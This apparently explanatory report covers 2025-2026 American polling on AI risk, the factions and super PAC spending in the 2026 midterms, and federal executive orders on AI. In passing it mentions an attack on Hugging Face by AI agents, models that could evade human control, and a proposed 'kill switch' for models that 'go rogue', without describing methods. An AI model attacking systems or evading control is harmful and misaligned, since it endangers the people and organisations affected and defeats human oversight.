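People can believe a warning without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

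Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public over AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as people who were themselves moved to act by warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they do have a strategy to promote, and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will produce laws on testing, audits and liability that also protect against catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns might produce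 only age limits on chatbots. Talking about children to win rules against extinction would also give opponents like Sacks good reason to accuse the campaigns of hidden motives.

The method ranks messages only against each other, so the theme that came last might still persuade people who saw nothing else. It also uses only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the average for mental health.

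Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test before the attack on Hugging Face and the industry's own alarm in 2026. They argued that extinction messages fail partly because people have no experience to relate them to. If that is right, a real attack by AI agents should have made the messages more effective. Polls since then have found widespread fear, but this doesn't show that the messages improved. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that about 60% of people were already worried about losing control of AI in 2025, when the extinction messages performed badly.

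Framings about jobs and children probably still have the advantage, although the gap may have narrowed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. It also reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, so the summer's events had evidently not changed how people expected AI to affect them personally.

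Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He brought up the film "Terminator", in which robots turn on humanity, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

### How many Americans fear extinction?

Estimates from 2026 range from about a quarter of Americans to almost three-quarters. Much of this gap comes from differences in the statements pollsters asked people to agree with.

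In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a liberal magazine, in late May and early June, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This was the lowest figure among these polls. In September, Politico polled more than 2,000 adults, and 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Later that month, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

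These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 10% can call extinction unlikely, accept it as a real possibility and still be very concerned. The attack on Hugging Face also came between the first poll and the other two, so fear may have grown over the summer. Unless a pollster repeats the same question, nobody can say how much of the apparent rise reflects a change in opinion.

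*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, in the Politico poll, about 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could wipe out humanity. About 17% of Americans were almost certain that it could. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt.

That last figure is surprisingly low, given that 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Many people must distrust these executives and still believe their warnings, which is reasonable if they think a company rarely calls its own product deadly for no reason. The low figure also suggests that Vance and Sacks have persuaded only a minority that the alarm is a business strategy.

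### What people would give up

Pollsters learn little from asking about AI safety unless respondents have to give something up for it. The sacrifices pollsters mention range from mild to severe, and support for caution tends to fall as the sacrifice becomes clearer.

Support for AI safety rules remains high when the stated downside is vague. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar result from a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted in May by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm. In that poll, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% said it should put promoting innovation first.

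That result is much more lopsided than the 60% who preferred safety in the conjoint experiment, even though Americans were among its most cautious participants. The Fox question offered only two values, and few people will say they oppose protecting the public. Carelessness explains little of the gap, since removing the roughly 39% of participants who failed a demanding attention test barely changed the experiment's results.

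Mentioning China does not always reduce support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes an earlier Fox News poll in which voters chose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but the pollsters did not tell them that being careful would put the United States behind.

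In March, Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes Scott Rasmussen's polls, asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to lead. 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% were unsure. In the September Politico poll, Americans were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of destruction.

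Different pollsters asked these questions at different times, so the decline is only suggestive. Both sides still have reason to worry. The 86% that safety advocates quote comes from a question that asked people to give up almost nothing. Growth-first advocates have tested their best argument on the public, and only a third of voters sided with them.

People also prefer conditions to outright bans. When Quinnipiac offered several options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Navigator Research, which advises progressive politicians and campaigners, found a similar preference in *Views of AI and data centers*. It tested two replies to the argument that data centers boost the economy, create jobs and keep the country competitive with China. The reply that accepted new data centers,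 but with protections for consumers and the environment and technology companies paying their fair share, had a net score of +44. The reply that called for slowing or stopping construction scored +4.

That makes Amodei's "pacing" an easier slogan to sell than a halt. But pacing is popular partly because it is vague. A poll that told people how many months of delay to expect, or which medical treatments might come later, could get very different answers.

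### Where the parties agree and disagree

Republicans and Democrats think alike about AI in some polls and are far apart in others. The most useful survey for explaining this is one that The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, conducted with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

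The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many gave protecting workers the same rating. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with other countries, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

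Putting the year's polls together shows how much depends on the subject of the question.

| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| Limited regulation is riskier than rules that might let China lead | 42% | 48% | Napolitan News Service |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | Landymore |
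| Companies should pause AI development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | Landymore |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Balara |

Republican and Democratic voters have similar views on what they want and on whether AI is dangerous. They differ more on how fast AI should advance and whether to work with other countries, but most Republicans think AI is moving too fast.

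Republicans and Democrats differ over competition with China on AI, but age divides people more than party does. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, which asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, without mentioning any trade-offs. Some 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

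Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think China was more advanced in AI (30% versus 43%), so the party gap does not come from greater Republican fear that China is winning. Among all adults, 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called the two equal and 33% were unsure. Most measurements put China behind, contrary to what many voters believe. Most of the public does not know that the United States leads, which matters for anyone who wants to use that lead to make time for safety testing.

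These party gaps are compatible with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about ideology. Their seven-country study measured economic views, and supporting a party involves much more than economics. A Republican and a Democrat might agree about public ownership but disagree about China or a president.

### Are voters following their leaders?

Most Republican voters put AI safety ahead of innovation just after Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, which suggests that they don't simply take their opinions on AI from their party. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken over the next two days, with a margin of error of four points and no named sponsor. Among Republicans, 73% said safety was their top priority for AI and 18% said innovation was, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, only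 40% approved of his handling of AI, and another 42% were unsure.

Republican voters had not yet adopted Trump's view of how dangerous AI is. Two days may be too short for a message to change opinions, but about half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast when AP-NORC asked at the end of the month.

Some of them may assume that Trump agrees with them. In the same poll, 28% of Republicans thought the president cared more about safety than innovation in AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Voters often assume that a politician they like shares their opinions, so a leader can disagree with supporters for some time without losing them.

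Trust in government to regulate AI follows party more closely than concern about AI does. In 2025, Pew found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Yet 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, a reversal of the parties' usual positions on regulation. The simplest explanation is that Republicans trusted a government their own party was running, although some may have expected it to regulate lightly. Either way, the growth-first claim that governments are too incompetent to regulate AI was less popular among Republican voters than among Democratic ones.

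A Fox News poll in spring 2026 found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. Republicans and Democrats may have switched positions when the presidency changed hands, which the overall figure wouldn't show. Voters can also distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test.

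Neither party has earned much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the Republicans and Democrats in that poll thought their own party was better on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would. Nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party, which suggests that many people who trust neither will still name one when pressed.

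The evidence so far fits the view that voters formed their fears of AI without much help from party leaders but judge the government by who runs it. This could change quickly, because voters tend to copy their party most on subjects they have thought little about, and many Republicans had no opinion of Trump's AI policy. A better test would show people the same safety law, attributed to either Trump or a leading Democrat. If Republican support jumped when the law was attributed to Trump, the current agreement between the parties' voters would be fragile.

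### Why a strong opinion may not decide a vote

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than voters in general to treat it as a leading political issue. Just 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction was likely, but 25% thought so and left AI off their list. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely.

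Part of the explanation may be that "likely" is an easy word to say to a pollster and that the danger seems far off. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Many voters may also doubt that their vote would make a difference, which would be understandable when 39% trust neither party on the subject. Theusch said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

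Voters still ranked the usual concerns above AI after September's alarms. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that more Americans than ever named inflation as the most important issue.

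AI can still affect how people vote through other issues. Voters angry about their electricity bills may blame data centers, and voters who have lost jobs may blame chatbots, even if they never name AI as a priority. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data center in their community. That fits the message test, in which messages about concrete harms did best.

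Voters' priorities can also change fast. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court had done it. A serious AI accident might similarly lead millions of people who already agree with the safety side to vote that way.

Until something like that happens, politicians can ignore the majority on AI at little risk. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, lobbyists and officials mostly decide the outcome. A few thousand people who will donate, campaign or change their vote over AI can have more influence than the 86% who support safety standards but vote on other issues.

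## Parties, factions and campaign money

In the 2026 midterm elections, several groups of donors with strong views on AI tried to elect members of Congress who shared them. They mostly used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. The two largest networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, because both parties are divided over whether AI rules should be strict.

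### Six factions

Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people shaping American AI policy into six factions. McQue (2026), in the NPR guide *The AI safety debate is confusing*, also rejects the idea of two opposing sides. The guide pictures Gebru, Amodei, Sacks, Hinton, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The table gives examples of who belongs to each of Gage's six factions.

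| Faction | What it wants | Prominent people and groups | Money | Main framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investors | Few rules, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Andreessen, Sacks; the Leading the Future network | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Growth-first |
| AI safety groups | Binding rules for frontier models | Amodei; the Public First network | Anthropic and AI researchers | Existential-risk |
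| AI ethics critics | Checks for bias, legal redress, a say for affected communities | Gebru's DAIR; civil rights groups | Charitable foundations, no campaign spending | Present-harms |
| Left populists | Less corporate control over AI, and protection for workers | Sanders; Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Present-harms |
| MAGA populists (from Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again") | Protection of workers, children and communities from big technology companies | Bannon, Hawley | No AI super PAC of their own | Present-harms |
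| Pragmatists | Compromises that can pass | Legislators and think tanks that work on the text of bills | No AI super PAC | Mixed |

These labels don't always match what the groups do. Gage calls the technology investors the "Tech Right", but Leading the Future gave as much to its Democratic arm as to its Republican one. Gage also describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a "pro-AI" ally of those investors, while The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train that is already harming children, workers and communities. The Alliance also spent about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers, the Michigan candidate who said Amodei's essay had convinced him to slow AI down. On this evidence, the Alliance is closer to the MAGA populists than to Andreessen.

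### The split on the right

The American Conservative describes three camps among Republicans. The skeptics, who include Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, come mostly from the party's religious and populist wings. They worry that AI will destroy jobs as suddenly as globalization did, damage family life and give a few companies enormous power, an outcome Bannon calls "technofeudalism". Many also draw on Christian social teaching, including a recent papal encyclical on the dangers of AI.

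Techno-optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen use the growth-first framing. They are the smallest camp, but they have plenty of money and a lot of influence in the White House. Most elected Republicans fall between the camps. They favor business and generally dislike regulation, but many have no firm opinion on AI. They usually side with the optimists and offer worried voters minor concessions, such as making data centers pay more for their electricity.

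The skeptics agree more easily on the problems than on the solutions. Protecting workers from automation could require economic intervention that Republicans normally oppose, so the skeptics' clearest proposals concern children's use of chatbots and where data centers are built. Hawley was already worried about data centers and rising electricity rates in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

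By the following summer, that worry had spread well beyond the populists. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported in August that candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data center projects their leaders had courted. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

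Some disputes divide the camps internally. Sacks wants American companies to be able to sell advanced chips to China, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales. Skeptics and optimists also disagree among themselves about whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

### The split on the left

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November without agreeing on what to do about AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes a party insider who told Irwin, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." The article describes several groups. Progressives led by Sanders want moratoriums and protections for workers, usually paid for by new taxes. Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions of the same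 ideas, such as agreements that give communities a share of a data center's benefits, or slower AI development instead of a ban. Others want to start with rules that most people accept, such as disclosure requirements that already exist in California and New York. A fourth group has adopted the requests of AI safety lobbyists, including independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports.

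The business-friendly group overlaps with supporters of "abundance", a movement named after a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Klein and Thompson argue that excessive rules have stopped the United States from building enough homes and clean energy. Anyone who agrees has good reason to prefer building data centers together with new power plants over banning either.

Safety advocates and critics of corporate power fear different things. Gage summarizes the left populists' view as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". If OpenAI built a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners, many safety advocates would feel that the worst danger had passed, while a populist would see a private company with more power than any government. Safety advocates would still be afraid if a public laboratory built a superintelligence that nobody could control, but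 populists would no longer have a complaint about ownership.

### One bill, different reasons

People with different fears can support the same law. Hawley's 2025 bill on federal evaluation of advanced models, for example, could appeal to safety advocates because evaluators might discover that a model can escape control, and to populists because it would make powerful companies answer to the public.

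Such a coalition may break up over details. If the bill covered only the few most capable models, it would address the danger safety advocates care about most, but not chatbots that harm children or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. Safety advocates might also accept a strict federal law that overrides state laws, but populists could reject the override if those state laws protected children or workers.

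The two groups are even more loosely united on pausing data center construction. A safety advocate may want a pause to slow the growth of computing power, while a local resident may want one to keep electricity bills down. If the developer offers to build its own power plant, that may satisfy the resident but not the safety advocate, because computing power would still grow just as fast.

Opponents of regulation form unlikely alliances too. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, point to a British parliamentary report that cited both Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, a leading critic of corporate concentration, as warning that large firms could capture AI regulation. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, so he has an interest in showing that his employer has allies on the left, but the two organizations did make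 similar arguments. Mehlman and Perault also note that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced an AI accountability bill together after failing to agree on how to regulate app stores.

### What organizations told the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and later published 10,068 of them. In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) compared what different groups wanted. They read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies and four from venture capital investors. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the full set by type of sender and "worldview". Each comment could have up to two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "public interest AI".

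The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The rest came from 16 large technology companies, 249 smaller ones (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 senders that Carvão and colleagues called "civil society".

Venture capital firms were the most opposed to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz complained of "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also stressed speed and American leadership. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors wanted federal law to override state law. IBM and Microsoft talked more about trust and documentation but preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic was the main exception in the industry. It said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. It also wanted tougher export controls, so it counted as a national security hawk as well as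 a safety advocate.

Advocacy groups and academics put more weight on risk, but mostly on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted more openness about the AI that government agencies buy. In another 463 comments in the civil society group, commenters offered no detailed policy but strongly opposed the direction of AI, often because they regarded its use of copyrighted work as theft. Concern about extinction had few organized supporters in this debate, though it had dominated the Bletchley summit less than 18 months earlier.

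The close reading is more reliable than the automatic sorting. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of worldviews, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Some labels also depend on the instructions. Carvão and colleagues told the model to label comments that stressed American leadership in a global race as "national security hawk", even though accelerationists use the same argument. Their "civil society" category includes trade associations and JPMorgan Chase along with thousands of private citizens. People who write to the White House about AI are not typical of the public, so the comments are not a "representative snapshot of America's opinions", as the paper calls them.

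### Who paid for the campaigns

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to political groups that do not have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose Fairshake network had helped allies and punished opponents in both parties in 2024.

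Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from these four people and Andreessen Horowitz at $125 million. The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, each received $20 million.

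Public First supports stronger safeguards. Its central organization, the nonprofit Public First Action, can legally keep its donors secret, but Anthropic has announced giving it $40 million. The nonprofit passed at least $24 million to three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not be used on elections. This restricts Anthropic's direct role, but a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections.

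Opponents of the technology investors outspent them on candidates. Of the $72.3 million, Gage attributes $27.9 million to the investors' side and $44.4 million to safety and left-populist groups. The writer Molly White separately counted $79 million across 68 seats. Groups had to file more reports by 3 December, so the totals may change.

Leading the Future kept just over $20 million for later. The $27.9 million covers only spending for or against candidates, and the published figures don't fully show what happened to the rest of its money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the three months to the end of September. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

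### The most expensive race

The two networks spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is still over two-fifths of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries.

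Bores lost, which was the result Leading the Future had spent money to get. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose growth over safety. Other legislators could still take Bores's defeat as a warning.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look successful. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

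### What happened in November

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate. The press reported spending of $4.8 million, although election filings showed $3.2 million by 6 November. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". According to Gage, the network's candidates also lost two other competitive races, one in Montana and one in North Carolina.

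Sorting the notable races by party makes the pattern clearer. The table leaves out the safe seats that Leading the Future won.

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer. Won: Pete Ricketts |

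All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI debate had paid for their advertising. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

Two left populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against ten candidates they considered too close to the AI industry, and all ten lost. (The count is 11 if Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican targeted by both groups, is counted twice.) Nine of the ten were Republicans, and many of those nine would probably have lost anyway, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. The swing to the Democrats cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, but one race is weak evidence that the groups' campaigns changed results.

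### Did voters choose safety over growth?

Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, called the election a "wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, made the more modest claim that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed their victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

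NBC's exit poll gives these claims some support, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS also reported over half, but the two networks have traditionally shared one exit poll, so its figure is probably not separate evidence.

Few voters named AI when pollsters asked for their single top issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centers, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

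The exit poll and Hashim's judgement are compatible, because a voter can call something a major factor without it changing their vote. For example, a lifelong Democrat who hates data centers counts towards the 56%. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, and those who did still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

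The results are also hard to treat as evidence of voters' views on AI safety, because the networks' ads were often about other things. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many of the networks' ads didn't mention AI. Leading the Future paid for one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups likewise praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

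Other campaigns did talk about technology. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found that Democrats ran anti-tech or anti-data center ads in more than 130 federal and governors' races. One ad in Montana featured Christiano, the researcher who fears an AI takeover, warning of human extinction. But the Democrats' House campaign committee mainly suggested attacking Republicans over tax breaks for data center developers, which is an argument about public money.

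Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests the issue stopped helping Democrats once Republicans had also turned against data centers. Democrats may also have used those ads more in difficult districts. A proper test would compare each candidate's result with the result expected from their party and district.

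Local ballot measures are the best evidence that voters rejected part of the growth-first program. Voters in ten states decided 41 proposals on data centers, most of them for bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. By most counts, the industry lost 40, and its only clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason magazine counts a second. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

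Most of these votes were about local effects. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates, water use and jobs as concerns in both parties, and PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* adds noise and property values. Someone can vote against a nearby data center and still hope that AI will lead to medical advances. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 41 places were not a random sample of the country.

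Voters concerned about their electricity bills may slow AI more than any safety law has. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states where many developers want to build. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the country's planned expansion in data center capacity.

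### Money after the election

Super PACs can also influence politicians without winning many races. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of its money, and that its losses have weakened that fear. Hashim expects the same for Leading the Future.

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, is counting on a committed minority of voters. He describes politics as "stitching together intense voters". Gun control and abortion have both mobilized such voters in some elections. The 3% who rank AI as their top issue could decide a close race if Carson is right and they would change their vote over it.

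Both networks say they will continue. Leading the Future says 2028 "will show who actually cares", and it has money left to spend in primaries, where turnout is low and advertising can matter more. A state legislator thinking of writing a bill like the RAISE Act still has to consider the $8.1 million the network spent against Bores.

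## How the framings are written into law

The framing of a statute or executive order is easiest to see in its opening purpose clause, which binds almost nobody. AI companies care more about the provisions that follow, which set out which models are covered, who checks them, who can stop a release, and what the penalties are for violations. Several laws framed around catastrophe require little more than paperwork. An administration whose official goal was AI dominance imposed the toughest restriction that any American government has yet put on a frontier model.

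### From "promise and peril" to "dominance"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which opened with a reference to AI's potential for "both promise and peril", drew on all three framings. Some parts promoted competition and easier visas for AI experts, some protected workers and civil rights, and some dealt with models that could help people build weapons or could evade human control.

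The main duty Biden's executive order placed on AI companies was to report information relevant to the risks of weapons and loss of control. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies had to report any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not have to pass the tests, and the order gave no official the power to delay a release.

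Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to undo whatever conflicted with that. In December 2025 he signed Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". This is hard to believe, because companies trained and released ever larger models during the nearly fifteen months Biden's order was in force.

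| Document | Stated purpose | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Must report large training runs and safety test results |
| Order 14179 (January 2025) | American AI dominance | No duties; officials undo conflicting Biden policies |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Winning a global race | No general duties; agencies test models for security risks in partnership with developers |
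| Order 14365 (December 2025) | A "minimally burdensome" national framework | No duties; federal lawyers challenge state laws that impose them |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Innovation and security together | May offer models for government review before release |

The AI Action Plan is less one-sided than its title, *Winning the Race*, suggests. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations concern faster construction, exports and fewer rules. But it also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a rule that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The administration kept much of Biden's program on AI-related weapons risks but dropped the requirement that developers report to the government and most of the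 language about fairness.

### When a growth-first government met a security risk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI security risks and trying to override state safety laws. According to EY, the administration announced on 5 May that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release.

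Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but canceled the signing. PBS quotes him explaining that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Sacks and other technology leaders had called him.

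Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June without a ceremony. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the government review period had dropped from 90 days to 30. In December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public models by 93 days. A 90-day wait before every release would use up almost all of that American lead, and a 30-day wait about a third. Neither would slow the research behind the next model, so the delay would affect customers more than the race to build superintelligence.

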